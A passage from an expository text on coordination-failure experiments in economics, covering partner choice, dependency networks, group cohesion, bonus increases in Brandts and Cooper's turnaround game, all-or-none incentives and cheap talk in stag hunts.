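Riedl and colleagues instead let players decide for themselves whom to interact with. Their subjects at Maastricht University played in groups of 8 or 24 for 30 rounds. In the control condition, everyone interacted with the whole group, as in the standard game. In the other condition, each player chose an effort level and, at the same time, which of the others to interact with. Two players became partners for the round only if both agreed. A player's payoff in points was

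(share of the others who are partners) × [60 + 20 × (lowest effort among the player and partners) − 10 × (own effort)].

When everyone is linked, the game is the same as the 1990 game. Each player chose one effort level for all partners. In both conditions, everyone could see the full record of choices.

If seven members of a group of eight choose 7 and one chooses 1, a player who chooses 7 and keeps all the links earns 10 points. Dropping the low chooser leaves six of seven possible partners, so the player earns six sevenths of 130, or about 111. Choosing 1 would earn 70. Playing 7 with only the other high choosers is better than playing 1 with the whole group as long as more than about 54% of the other players choose 7. The remaining players therefore still do better at 7 after dropping up to three low choosers from a group of eight, or up to ten from a group of 24.

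Excluding one person also costs the others less in a larger group. If one member chooses 6 and everyone else chooses 7, the others earn 110 each if they keep that member. If they exclude that member, they each earn 111 in a group of eight and 124 in a group of 24.

The results were very different in the two conditions:

| Group size | Condition | Average effort | Average group minimum | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
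|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Fixed group | 4.00 | 2.93 | 61% |
| 8 | Partner choice | 6.85 | 6.27 | 88% |
| 24 | Fixed group | 1.78 | 1.00 | 48% |
| 24 | Partner choice | 6.83 | 5.41 | 78% |

These averages cover all 30 rounds, including the early ones, when players who dropped links lost earnings. Nine of the ten groups of eight with partner choice reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. In two of the three groups of 24, everybody chose 7 from the tenth round until shortly before the end. There were only three large groups in each condition, but their results do not overlap between conditions.

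Riedl and colleagues applied Young's argument about rare mistakes to both conditions and predicted that, in the long run, everyone would interact with everyone else and choose the lowest effort. The players did interact with everyone, but they chose the highest effort.

The final networks were nearly always complete, so partner choice did not work by sorting ambitious and cautious players into separate clusters. From the tenth round on, every possible link was in place in nine of the ten groups of eight. Of the 72 people who had partner choice in groups of 24, only one repeatedly chose low effort and ended up with few partners.

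Exclusion explains the pattern better. Players dropped a partner in only 0.6% of cases when the partner's effort had been at least as high as their own, but in 38.5% of cases when it had been lower than their own and the lowest in their neighbourhood. Most of the excluded low choosers kept asking to be let back in, and in 88 of 120 cases they had raised their effort by the next round. The share of links in place fell to 74% by the third round in the groups of eight and to 59% in the groups of 24, then rose to nearly 100%.

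Sorting still mattered in the early rounds because it let players who chose high effort keep choosing 7 together instead of cutting their effort to protect themselves. The cluster then readmitted players who had shown they would match that effort. This resembles Weber's procedure, except that the players decided when to grow the group and could also shrink it.

Riedl and colleagues could not directly test whether exclusion made people raise their effort more than they would have anyway, because nearly everyone who chose low effort was excluded by everybody. The pattern of responses suggests that it did, and the option to choose partners had a large overall effect compared with fixed groups. In the groups of 24, the option seems to have had an effect before anyone used it. In the first round, 65% chose 7 with partner choice, compared with 44% without it. There was no such difference in the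 groups of eight.

Play in the last few rounds is another hint that the threat of exclusion mattered. In six of the ten groups of eight, at least one player lowered their effort in these rounds, which costs that player money if the others stay at 7. Some players may have expected others to lower theirs once there was no later round in which to exclude them.

In 52% of cases, players who dropped a partner earned less in that round than if they had kept the link, often because other low choosers remained among their partners. They were giving up earnings either to do better in later rounds or to punish low effort. Exclusion also requires that people can drop one partner and keep the others. Riedl and colleagues point out that a person who moves house to escape one bad neighbour also leaves the good ones.

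### Depending on only some of the group

In many organisations, people depend on some colleagues and not on others. Hoelzemann and Li modelled this by linking players in a minimum-effort game through a network. A player's payoff depended on their own effort and the lowest effort among the players they were linked to. Links could run one way, so that one player depended on another but not the reverse. The 421 subjects in Sydney played ten rounds in fixed groups and saw everyone's choices after each round.

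In Australian dollars, a player earned

6 + 3 × (lowest relevant effort) − 2 × (own effort).

Each step of effort was worthwhile only if a player was at least two thirds confident that it would raise the minimum effort that determined their payoff. A player who chose 7 would lose $5 if anyone they depended on chose 1.

In one network of six, each player after the first depended only on the player just before them, like workers on a production line. In a denser version, each player depended on everyone before them. Hoelzemann and Li then added one link to each network, which made the first player depend on the last and so closed a loop. Average effort in the final round was:

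| Network of six players | No loop | One link added to close a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Each depends on the player before | 6.52 | 4.90 |
| Each depends on all players before | 6.72 | 2.08 |

Without a loop, the first player depends on nobody and does best by choosing 7, the highest effort. If the second player understands this, they should choose 7 as well, and so on down the line, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 7. Adding a link that closes the loop makes every player depend on another, and any common effort level becomes an equilibrium. One player's doubt can then spread round the loop and give that player reason to choose even less.

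Over the ten rounds, effort rose in the networks without loops and fell in the dense network with loops. In two groups of twelve playing a dense network without loops, all 24 people chose 7 by the last round, so group size did not prevent coordination when players' doubts could not feed back to them. Effort in the networks without loops tended to be a little lower for players further down the line. In the line of six, it fell from 6.80 for the first player to 6.00 for the last, whose payoff depended on effort staying high across more links.

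Hoelzemann and Li also separated a group's size from the number of people each member depends on. In a ring where every player depended on one other, average final effort was 4.50 with two players, 4.13 with both three and four, and 4.90 with six. The differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that large groups fail to coordinate in the ordinary minimum-effort game mainly because each player depends on so many others, not because the group itself is large.

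Another possible explanation for the success of the networks without loops is that the first player sets a visible example. To test this, the experimenters took the two six-player networks that had loops and added a seventh player who depended on nobody. Average effort among the other six did not improve, whether or not one of them depended on the new player. In the dense network, average effort was 1.69 with a link to the new player and 1.08 without one. Knowing that one player will choose 7 evidently does little to raise effort among players who still depend on the others' choices.

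These results apply more narrowly to coordination failure than the contrast in the table suggests. Removing the loop leaves the game with a single equilibrium, so players no longer have to choose between equilibria. An organisation that can arrange its work in a line can avoid the problem this way, but the result does not help a team whose members depend on each other.

### Friends and strangers

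Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, kept the payoffs fixed and varied how well the players knew each other. They asked people in Nottingham to bring three acquaintances to the laboratory, kept 47 of these groups of four together, and mixed the others into 18 groups of people who mostly didn't know each other.

Groups of four played eight rounds of a minimum-effort game with five effort levels. Each step up in effort cost a player 50 points and each step up in the group's minimum earned 60, so to expect a gain from raising effort, a player had to be 83% confident that the other three would match it. Players learned only the group minimum after each round. By the last round, nearly 80% of the groups of non-friends had a minimum of 1.

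After the game, each person privately rated how close they were to each of the other three group members, using a picture of overlapping circles and a question about how far they would use the word "we" for the two of them. The closeness rating is the average of the two answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Gächter and colleagues measured a group's cohesion by averaging the lowest ratings given by each of its four members. Cohesion averaged 3.81 among friends and 1.84 among non-friends.

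In the final round, minimum effort was about 0.55 levels higher for each additional point on the cohesion scale. A team in Birmingham ran a pre-registered replication with 69 new groups and found a difference of 0.41 levels. Groups with high cohesion started with higher effort and kept more of it, while groups with low cohesion fell towards 1. High cohesion seemed necessary for a high minimum but did not guarantee one. Even in the most cohesive third or so of the groups, average individual effort in the last round was only about 3.

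To test whether playing well together makes people feel closer, rather than the reverse, Gächter and colleagues ran another experiment in which 43 groups rated their closeness a week before the game and again after it. The two sets of group scores were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and the changes were unrelated to how well the group had done.

To judge the size of the effect, the experimenters paid groups of strangers more for each step of the minimum. They had to raise the reward from 60 points to 220 to get the average minimum they predicted for a cohesion score of about 6. At 220 points, a player needs only 23% confidence in the others, instead of 83%. The comparison relies on extrapolation, since no group in the Nottingham experiment scored above 5.5, but it suggests that close relationships can be worth a good deal of money in a game like this.

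Friends might plan to share their winnings afterwards. When strangers were certain to have their earnings pooled and divided, the average minimum rose to 2.73, but with only a 50% chance of pooling it was barely above 1. An informal understanding between friends would probably be uncertain too, so it is unlikely to account for most of the effect.

### Caring and expecting

Close friends may choose high effort because they care what the others earn, or because they expect the others to choose it too. In Birmingham, Gächter and colleagues asked players after each choice to guess the group's minimum effort, and later measured how they would divide money with another member. They then estimated how much of the link between group cohesion and minimum effort each measure accounted for.

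An increase of one standard deviation in cohesion went with an increase of about 0.43 standard deviations in the minimum. Expectations alone accounted for 56% of this, and another 27% came from people who cared more about the others also expecting more of them. Neither measure explained the remaining 17%. Caring about the others had no detectable effect on the minimum except through expectations.

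The estimate probably overstates the importance of expectations. Players stated their guesses just after choosing their effort, so some may have matched their guess to that choice. In later rounds, the guesses also reflected the minimums the group had already produced. Other differences between close and distant groups could also have affected both expectations and effort.

The payoffs give an independent reason to think that caring about the other players would not be enough on its own in this game. Suppose a player gives weight *w* to the average earnings of the others and 1 − *w* to their own. Raising the minimum helps everybody equally, so its value to the player does not change, but the player counts only 1 − *w* of their own cost. The cost *c* in the 1/*n* rule described earlier therefore becomes (1 − *w*)*c*. With four players and a cost of five sixths, high effort is favoured only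 if *w* is above 0.7. Few people put that much weight on others' earnings, even when the others are friends. Pooling everyone's earnings is equivalent to a *w* of 0.75, only just above the threshold, which fits the middling result of the pooling experiment.

A pair needs a much lower *w*. Goeree and Holt's pairs mostly fell to low effort when its cost was 0.75, but by the same calculation a *w* of one third is enough to favour high effort. In 2011, Roy Chen and Yan Chen gave strangers a shared group identity in the laboratory and had them play a game with this cost in randomly matched pairs. Players who shared an identity came close to efficient effort. Chen and Chen attribute this to people caring more about members of their own group, which reduces the strategic risk. This finding does not necessarily conflict with the Birmingham estimate, since caring can lead to high effort far more easily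 in a pair than in a group of four with high costs.

Knowing that the other players belong to the same organisation doesn't seem to be enough to prevent coordination failure in the harder game. Gächter and colleagues ran it with 44 trainees of a Swiss army officer programme, who knew that their group members were also in the programme but not which trainees they were. Eight of the eleven groups fell to the lowest effort.

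### Risk attitude, patience and ability

The results for friends suggest that relationships matter, but some people may also be better at coordinating with anyone. In *Patience and coordination in the repeated stag hunt*, Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2011) had 167 students at George Mason University play ten rounds of a stag hunt with a fixed, anonymous partner. They measured attitude to risk with 20 choices between lotteries, cognitive ability with a 45-minute test of visual patterns, and patience with 20 choices between $10 the next day and a larger sum, from $10.50 to $20, a week later.

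Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that pairs with more patient members reached the efficient outcome more often and earned more. Risk attitude and cognitive ability had no detectable effect on any measure of behaviour or success. These results held when they controlled for personality traits and demographic characteristics.

Risk attitude did not matter, possibly because the game was repeated. Players learned only their own earnings, and only those who hunted stag could infer their partner's choice from them. Hunting stag therefore also gave players information they could use in later rounds.

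Patience is harder to interpret. The ten rounds took place in one sitting, so a player who lost money in the first round could earn it back within minutes. The test may have measured a general willingness to give something up now for a later gain. It could also have measured trust, since choosing the later sum meant believing the experimenters would pay. The experimenters tried to limit this by delaying even the early payment by a day and giving participants a signed contract.

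The results also differ from those of two other experiments, which used larger groups and different games. Al-Ubaydli's earlier study with computer players linked risk tolerance to choosing the risky action, and in the Copenhagen experiment scores on a test of reflective thinking predicted a group's final minimum. At most, the evidence suggests that no single trait of this kind predicts coordination across games.

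Gill and colleagues looked for traits that predict success in a longer-lasting team. Their 606 subjects played a series of matches, each with a new random partner. In each round of a match, both partners first decided whether to pay a cost *c* to raise the reward for a successful team task by *b* for the rest of the match. They then saw each other's investments and chose between the team task and a safe individual task, as in a stag hunt.

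An investment gives each partner *b* in every remaining round in which both choose the team task. If both choose it in all *k* remaining rounds, the investor gains *bk* and the pair gains 2*bk*. If the cost of investing, *c*, is four times *b*, a player who cared only about their own earnings would stop investing with fewer than four rounds left, although investing would not reduce the pair's earnings until only one round remained. Subjects invested less than was best for the pair, but they invested more when each investment raised the team reward by a larger amount. There was some evidence that investing signalled an intention to choose the team task.

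Before the main game, Gill and colleagues had each subject play seven stag hunts and used the choices to score their tendency to coordinate. They also measured theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, with a test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. They had registered both measures in advance as possible predictors.

Subjects who scored higher on theory of mind or on the tendency to coordinate were more likely to invest and to choose the team task. Pairs reached full efficiency in 43% of matches. A pair was about 5 percentage points more likely to do so if its average theory-of-mind score was one standard deviation higher, and 7 points more likely if its average score for the tendency to coordinate was one standard deviation higher. Cognitive ability had only weak effects.

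These effects are modest. The larger one is less surprising because it uses people's choices in one set of stag hunts to predict their choices in another. The theory-of-mind result is more informative because a test of reading faces has no obvious connection to the payoffs. It fits the idea that coordination depends on predicting what other people will do. However, the study only measured theory of mind, so it cannot show that training people to read others would make their teams more efficient.

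## Raising the bonus after coordination has failed

Experimenters have mostly tried slow growth and partner choice on groups that had not yet failed. A group that has settled on the lowest effort is a harder case, because its members have repeatedly watched each other choose it. Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether money can raise effort in such a group. They let groups fail, then raised the reward for joint effort by different amounts, and later lowered it again in some groups.

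The article's main findings are that a higher reward improves coordination, that a large increase works no better than a small one, and that lowering the reward afterwards has little effect. The working paper that preceded it, Brandts and Cooper's *A Change Would Do You Good* (2004), reports the same findings and gives the detailed figures, which only partly support the claim about lowering the reward.

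### The turnaround game

Four "employees" form a "firm" and stay together for thirty rounds. In each round, every employee decides how many of 40 working hours to spend on one of two activities, in steps of ten. The instructions called it Activity A, but it plays the part of effort. In experimental pesetas, 500 of which were worth a dollar or a euro, an employee earns

200 − 5 × (own effort) + *B* × (lowest effort in the firm),

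where *B* is the bonus rate. The firm earns 100 + (60 − 4*B*) × (lowest effort), but nobody received this money. Subjects knew that a computer played the manager and set the bonus, so they had no reason to see a higher bonus as a kindness to repay.

Suppose everyone is at 0 and one employee considers moving to 10. The extra effort costs 50 pesetas for certain. If the other three make the same move, the bonus adds 10*B*. At a bonus of 6, the employee therefore risks 50 to gain 10, and breaks even when the probability *P* that all three others move satisfies

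200 = 150 × (1 − *P*) + 210 × *P*,

which gives *P* = 5/6. If the others decide independently, each must be 94% likely to move. At a bonus of 14, a successful joint move pays 290 instead of 210, so *P* falls to 5/14 and the confidence needed in each colleague to about 71%.

The working paper gives 5/11 and 76% for the bonus of 14, and *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* (Brandts 2009), an overview for general readers, repeats both numbers. Both are wrong. The payoff tables in both works give a probability of 5/14, and 5/11 would be right for a bonus of 11. The correction makes the highest bonus look more attractive, so its weak results are harder to explain.

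| Bonus | Pay if all choose 40 | Confidence needed that all three others will move up | Confidence needed in each | Rounds of joint 40 that repay one round at 40 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 240 | 83% | 94% | 5 |
| 8 | 320 | 63% | 85% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 400 | 50% | 79% | 1 |
| 14 | 560 | 36% | 71% | 0.6 |

The last column applies to an employee who wants to lead. An employee who chooses 40 while somebody else stays at 0 earns nothing that round instead of the safe 200. The leader then needs five rounds of full cooperation to recover the loss at a bonus of 6, but one round is more than enough at a bonus of 14.

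Brandts and Cooper started every firm at a bonus of 6 for ten rounds. This is the lowest whole number at which positive effort can pay at all, and they chose it because they wanted firms to fail. They announced the bonus for each later block of ten rounds just before the block began:

| Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
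| 6 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 | 10 |

Half the firms were in Barcelona and half in Cleveland, except that Brandts and Cooper dropped one firm from each of two treatments because one of its members had already taken part. After every round, employees saw their firm's four effort levels, sorted from highest to lowest, without names.

### What a higher bonus did

Coordination failed in most firms, as the experimenters intended. Average effort fell from 20.9 in the first round to 8.3 in the tenth, when 45 of the 58 firms had a minimum effort of 0. In 26 of those firms all four employees chose 0, and only two had a single employee holding the others back. A few firms instead settled at an effort of 40.

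In round 11, the bonus went up in 48 firms. By round 20, 33 of them had a higher minimum than in round 10, and four of the others could not improve because their minimum was already 40. Of the 38 firms that had been at a minimum of 0, 15 had all four employees at 40 in round 20, 12 had improved only partly, and 11 still had a minimum of 0.

In ten firms the bonus stayed at 6, so they show the effect of the interruption alone. Their average effort rose from 9.0 to 16.3 when the second block began, much as it did after restarts in the Copenhagen experiment, but it was back at its old level by round 15. The average minimum stayed flat because too few people in the same firm raised their effort. In firms where the bonus rose, average effort went from 8.1 to 24.3 in a single round.

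The next table gives the average effort at each bonus alongside the predictions of the logit equilibrium described earlier, in which people choose better-paying actions more often but not always. Brandts and Cooper estimated the amount of noise from the first ten rounds and then predicted the remaining rounds.

| Bonus in rounds 11–20 | Predicted average effort | Actual, rounds 11–15 | Actual, rounds 16–20 |
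|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 12.6 | 29.4 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 24.2 | 34.7 |
| 14 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 25.7 |

All three increases in the bonus raised effort, but larger increases did not raise it more, even though effort could have gone much higher. Among the firms whose minimum effort had been 0, 8 of the 14 with a bonus of 8 or 10 had everyone choosing an effort of 40 in round 20, compared with 7 of the 24 with a bonus of 14.

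Even the small raise, from 6 to 8, changed the incentives considerably. It tripled the net gain from a successful joint step, from 10 pesetas to 30, and lowered the confidence a player needs that all three colleagues will follow from 83% to 63%. The experiment therefore does not show that a token raise would work. Raises beyond 8 brought no further improvement, even though a bonus of 14 lowers the required confidence to 36%.

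### A signal to move together

Brandts and Cooper think most subjects understood early on that everyone would be better off at 40. But nobody gains by moving alone, and with no way to talk, the employees could not agree on when to move together. A bonus increase that everybody sees at the same time gives them an occasion to try. Brandts and Cooper compare it to the focal points of Thomas Schelling, the economist who observed that people trying to meet in New York without having agreed on a place would have gone to Grand Central Station, because everyone knew it and knew that the others did.

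On this account, the number of employees who treat the raise as a cue for a big change should matter a great deal. Brandts and Cooper called an employee a strong responder if their effort rose by at least two levels between rounds 10 and 11. Each of the 38 firms that started at a minimum of 0 had at least one strong responder.

| Strong responders in the firm | Firms | Average minimum in round 20 |
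|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 15 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 28.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 30.0 |

Other measures of the first response predicted much less. The 15 firms whose minimum was still 0 in round 11 reached an average minimum of 22.7 by round 20, no worse than the 19.4 reached by the 17 firms whose minimum had risen to 10. The number of employees who raised their effort by any amount also made little difference. One employee's failure to raise effort in round 11 evidently did not prevent a firm from recovering, as long as several others had raised theirs by a large amount.

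The relationship in the table just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. Brandts and Cooper also did not assign strong responders to firms at random. Hopeful signs during the first ten rounds would make someone more likely to jump in round 11, and would also make the firm more likely to recover anyway. So the table is consistent with leaders causing recoveries, but does not establish that they do.

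Followers who chose 0 in round 11, when many of their colleagues were trying something higher, chose 14.2 on average in round 12. Some had been alone at the minimum, so moving up was the better reply to what they had just seen. Others had shared the minimum and would have gained nothing by moving alone, but they still went up to 11.3 on average. They seem to have expected the other low choosers to move too.

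The signal probably doesn't explain the whole recovery, because the start of a new block was also a public event, and in the control firms it had no lasting effect. Unlike a restart alone, the raise gave each employee a better reason to increase effort and a reason to think the others had one too. Brandts and Cooper did not ask subjects what they expected or test a public cue that left payoffs unchanged, such as a suggestion that everybody choose 40 in the next round, so their design cannot separate the cue's contribution to the recovery from the money's.

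### Theories that miss the recovery

Dividing the employee's pay by the bonus rate *B* puts the game in the standard form for the 1/*n* rule, with an effort cost of 5/*B* for each unit of the minimum. With four players, the rule favours high effort only if 5/*B* is below one quarter, which requires a bonus above 20. It therefore predicts zero effort at bonuses of 6, 8, 10 and 14. A sensible manager would not set a bonus above 20, because the firm loses money on every unit of output once the bonus is above 15.

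The logit predictions in the table of average efforts have a milder version of the same problem. Because high effort is unattractive at every bonus used, the predicted average changes by less than 2 hours between a bonus of 6 and one of 14, whereas actual effort at least doubled. The noise equilibrium also doesn't depend on past play, so it cannot explain why a group at a bonus of 6 behaves differently after playing at 14.

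Ordinary equilibrium analysis does not predict how a higher bonus will affect effort. Any sequence in which all players choose the same one of the five effort levels in each round is an equilibrium of the thirty-round game, including one in which effort collapses every time the bonus rises.

Brandts and Cooper therefore turned to a learning model called experience-weighted attraction. Each simulated employee keeps a score for every effort level. After each round, the scores rise for choices that paid well and, to a lesser degree, for choices that would have paid well. The employee then favours the levels with the highest scores. To improve the model, they added some employees who predict what these learners will do, and others who also consider how their own choice will affect the learners in the next round. They estimated the model from the rounds played at a bonus of 6 and ran 1,000 simulations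 for each bonus.

Simulated effort rose a little in round 11, fell back in round 12 and eventually dropped below its level before the bonus increase. Tripling the number of far-sighted employees made the initial rise larger but did not stop the decline. The simulated employees who chose 0 in round 11 averaged only 2.6 in round 12, while the real ones averaged 14.2. The model included some leaders but no employees who change their minds when they see others take a risk.

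Brandts and Cooper suggest that employees who have been playing one round at a time can learn foresight from the leaders, work out what they are doing and join in. The failure of one model is weak support for this reasonable guess. The far-sighted employees in the simulations looked only one round ahead, because fitting a version that looked two rounds ahead would have taken an estimated twelve years of computing time. An employee who considers all nine remaining rounds at a bonus of 14 has a much stronger reason to keep leading than one who considers only the next round. Brandts and Cooper also estimated the model entirely from rounds in which higher effort was hardly ever profitable, so the data contained little evidence of how people respond when it is.

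### Taking the bonus away again

When everyone chooses an effort of 40, raising the bonus from 6 to 14 cuts the firm's earnings from 1,540 to 260 a round. A manager would therefore like to raise the bonus to increase effort and then lower it again, which Brandts and Cooper call shock therapy.

Brandts and Cooper tested this on 19 firms that had a bonus of 14 in rounds 11 to 20. Ten of the 19 had the same minimum in round 29 as in round 20, compared with nine of the ten firms that kept the higher bonus. (They used round 29 because a computer error destroyed the final round's data for some firms.) The average minimum rose in the firms whose bonus fell to 10.

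The firms whose bonus went all the way back to 6 did less well. Their average minimum effort fell sharply, although it stayed above its level in the first ten rounds. Eight of the ten had climbed above 0 by round 20. In two of these, everyone was at 40 and stayed there to the end. In the other six, at least one person cut their effort below the old minimum as soon as the bonus fell. Two of those six recovered because the other employees held their effort steady until the defectors raised theirs again. In the remaining four, somebody who had not cut in round 21 did so in round 22, and the firm settled at a lower level.

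Half of the firms that had improved kept their gains after losing the whole raise. The published article's statement that reductions have "little effect on behavior" fits the partial cut well but is too strong for the full cut. The evidence also covers only ten rounds after the cut, too few to give much support to the working paper's references to permanent improvements.

Even this mixed result is much better than the one in Texas in 1990, where groups that had nearly all chosen 7 while effort was free dropped to 1 soon after it began to cost money again. The Texas groups were three to four times as large and had poorer information. The precedents probably also meant different things. Employees who choose 40 at a bonus of 14 round after round each risk losing 200 pesetas, so they show a trust in one another that choosing 7 when effort is free does not.

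Withdrawing the raise can profit the firm even when much of the gain in effort disappears. If a cut from 14 to 6 lowered the minimum from 40 to 10, the firm would earn 460 a round instead of 260. Employees fare worse. If they all stay at 40 at a bonus of 6, they earn 240 each, only 40 more than the 200 they could get by making no effort.

A failed raise costs the firm nothing in this game, because the firm pays the bonus only on the minimum. A firm stuck at 0 earns 100 whatever the bonus rate. A raise therefore seems riskless only if the firm would otherwise have produced nothing. For a firm already at 40, raising the bonus rate from 6 to 14 would cost 1,280 pesetas a round.

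Waiting longer before raising the bonus did some harm, though Brandts and Cooper call this the most tenuous of their conclusions. Ten firms stayed at a bonus of 6 for twenty rounds before going to 14. In the first few rounds after the raise, they did as well as firms that had waited only ten rounds. They did worse later, because people who had raised their effort early on gave up sooner when colleagues were slow to follow. The difference was statistically significant under one way of allowing for repeated choices by the same people, but not under the more cautious one. Brandts's 2009 overview describes the other five treatments but not this one.

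### The weak result at 14

The highest bonus did worst, contrary to standard economic theory. According to the table of required confidence, a bonus of 14 should have made it easy to lead and attractive to follow. In firms whose bonus stayed the same from round 11 on, the average minimum effort in rounds 21 to 30 was 28.6 at a bonus of 8, 36.5 at 10 and 22.8 at 14. By the firm's profit formula, these minimums give profits of 901, 830 and 191 pesetas a round. The average firm had earned 311 in round 10, when the bonus was 6 and most firms were stuck, so a permanent bonus of 14 was worse for the firm than keeping the bonus at 6.

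Brandts and Cooper think the effect is too robust to be a statistical accident. Their only explanation, which they call pure speculation, is that people at a bonus of 14 were already earning a lot and did not bother to work out how to earn more. That could apply to firms whose minimum had risen partway, but it is hard to see how it applies to firms at a minimum of 0, where employees earned the same 200 as before.

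Chance seems a more likely explanation than Brandts and Cooper allow. Each firm is a single independent observation because its four members influence one another from the first round. If the size of the bonus made no difference, a gap as unlikely as 8 of 14 firms against 7 of 24 would turn up about one time in six. Brandts and Cooper's cautious test finds lower effort at a bonus of 14 than at 10, with a p-value of about 8%, and no reliable difference between 14 and 8.

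The comparisons in rounds 21 to 30 add less evidence than they seem to, because they involve many of the same firms. The better performance after a cut from 14 to 10 could also be a response to the change itself. Crawford noticed in the median games of 1991 that almost any change in the rules tended to be followed by better coordination, and informally called this a bell-ringing effect. The cut was such a change, whereas the firms that stayed at 14 were told only that nothing had changed.

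Small samples are less of a problem for the broader finding that larger raises work no better. The rough 95% range for the difference in full recovery rates runs from 60 percentage points lower with a bonus of 14 than with the two smaller bonuses to 4 points higher. The extra money may well have no effect, but it is unlikely to improve recovery much.

### Seeing what colleagues do

Employees in these firms could see all four effort levels, and the recoveries depended on some people following others. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations*, tested whether this information was necessary for recovery. After each round, employees in half of the firms saw every effort level, while those in the other half learned only the minimum. The bonus was either 6 for ten rounds and then 10 for twenty, or 10 for twenty rounds and then 6 for ten. Each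 of the four combinations of information and bonus sequence had nine or ten firms.

Firms that started with a bonus of 6 did equally badly for the first ten rounds, whether their members saw everyone's effort or only the minimum. When the bonus rose in round 11, the average minimum increased by a similar amount in both conditions. From round 12, it kept rising in firms whose members saw everyone's effort, but it stopped rising in firms whose members saw only the minimum, and individual effort in those firms began to fall.

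Brandts and Cooper traced the difference to leaders, the employees whose effort in the previous round had been above the firm's minimum. Laggards, whose effort had equaled the minimum, raised it slightly on average in both conditions. Leaders cut their effort in both, but by 75% more when they could see only the minimum. Without the full list of efforts, a leader cannot tell whether only one colleague still needs to catch up.

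The nine firms that had full feedback and whose bonus rose from 6 to 10 are probably the same nine as in the earlier study. The treatment is identical, both working papers report dropping one firm because a participant had taken part before, and both mention an odd fall in effort in round 20 caused by a few people. That treatment was the most successful in the earlier study, so if those nine firms did well by chance, the comparison exaggerates how much the extra information helps.

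For firms that began at a bonus of 10, seeing everyone's effort helped from the start by stopping the early decline. The later cut to 6 made no clear difference in either condition, since most firms stayed roughly where they were. The published version, *Observability and overcoming coordination failure in organizations* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006), likewise reports that full information helps a group recover from coordination failure but does not affect whether a successful group falls into it.

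Among firms with full feedback, those that had first failed to coordinate at a bonus of 6 did worse in the first five rounds after the raise to 10 than firms that had started at 10, but they ended up with higher effort. Both groups then faced the same payoffs, and ten bad rounds should, if anything, have made employees more pessimistic. The result makes sense under the signalling explanation if a raise prompts employees to try together in a way that an ordinary starting bonus does not.

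In firms whose members saw only the minimum effort, individual effort rose sharply in the first round after the bonus was cut from 10 to 6, although the cut had made high effort less rewarding. These attempts to coordinate soon failed. A public change can therefore prompt people to raise their effort even when it makes the payoffs worse, but whether effort stays high depends on other things, including what people can see of one another's effort.

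### All-or-none rewards and penalties

A bonus rate pays more for each increase in effort that the whole group makes. Managers often instead offer a flat sum that everyone gets only if the group hits a target. Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, tested such incentives on groups that had already reached the inefficient equilibrium of a minimum-effort game. They used rewards in some groups and penalties in others, made the sums either substantial or nominal, and tied them either to the efficient equilibrium alone or to several outcomes.

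All of these incentives improved coordination while they were in place. When Hamman and colleagues removed them, groups tended to fall back to the inefficient outcome. This general pattern held for every kind of incentive, though the kinds differed somewhat.

The payoffs of the turnaround game can illustrate how such a reward works, although Hamman and colleagues used a different game. At a bonus of 6, an employee who jumps from 0 to 40 loses 200 if somebody stays at 0 and gains 40 if everyone jumps, so the jump requires 83% confidence that all three others will make it. A flat reward of 100 for a minimum of 40 lowers the required confidence to 59%. A group that moves up only to 10 or 20 gets nothing from the flat reward, whereas a higher bonus rate also pays for partial success. Removing the reward raises the required confidence back to 83%.

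Hamman and colleagues contrast their results with the more lasting gains in other recent work, but their disagreement with Brandts and Cooper is smaller than the two abstracts suggest. Removing an all-or-none incentive restores the original game, so their results should be compared with Brandts and Cooper's ten firms whose bonus went back to 6, not with those whose bonus fell only to 10. Among those ten firms, half of the groups that had improved lost ground within ten rounds.

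The remaining difference could come from the kind of incentive. Members of a group that reached the top to collect a prize may reasonably expect each other to stop when the prize does, whereas a group under a higher bonus rate was doing the same job for better pay and afterwards goes on doing it for less. But the experiments also differ in other ways, and nobody has varied the type of incentive while keeping the game, the group and the information the same. The safest reading is that a temporary incentive reliably gets groups to move up but only sometimes keeps them there after it ends.

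## Communication, leadership and commitment

If raising a bonus helps partly because it signals when to move together, a message might serve the same purpose. In most communication experiments, players send free, non-binding messages, known in economics as cheap talk, before they choose.

In theory, cheap talk need not change how people play. Players can ignore what they hear, so every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when talk is possible. If everyone ignores announcements, no one has a reason to listen to them or to word them carefully. Talk helps only if listeners have some reason to believe that a player's announcement indicates what that player will do.

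### Aumann's objection

The economist Joseph Farrell gave such a reason in 1988. In the version in the research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a stag hunter announces "stag". If the partner believes it, the partner does best by hunting stag, and then so does the speaker. The announcement is self-committing because a speaker whose partner believes it wants to carry it out.

Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that this is not enough to make the announcement believable. In Aumann's example, two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each. If the players choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter nothing. Experimenters later used a version on the same scale as the 1992 stag hunt:

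| Your choice | The other player chooses stag | The other player chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, in both games | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hare, in the 1992 game | 800 | 800 |
| Hare, in Aumann's kind of game | 900 | 700 |

In the 1992 game, a player who has decided to hunt hare because the partner seems unreliable earns 800 whatever the partner does, and so gains nothing by misleading the partner. In Aumann's kind of game, the same player earns 900 if the partner hunts stag and 700 if not. The player gains 200 points by persuading the partner to hunt stag, and so announces "stag" while planning to hunt hare. A player who means to hunt stag makes the same announcement, so the partner learns nothing from it and still needs 87.5% confidence that the player will hunt stag before stag is the better choice.

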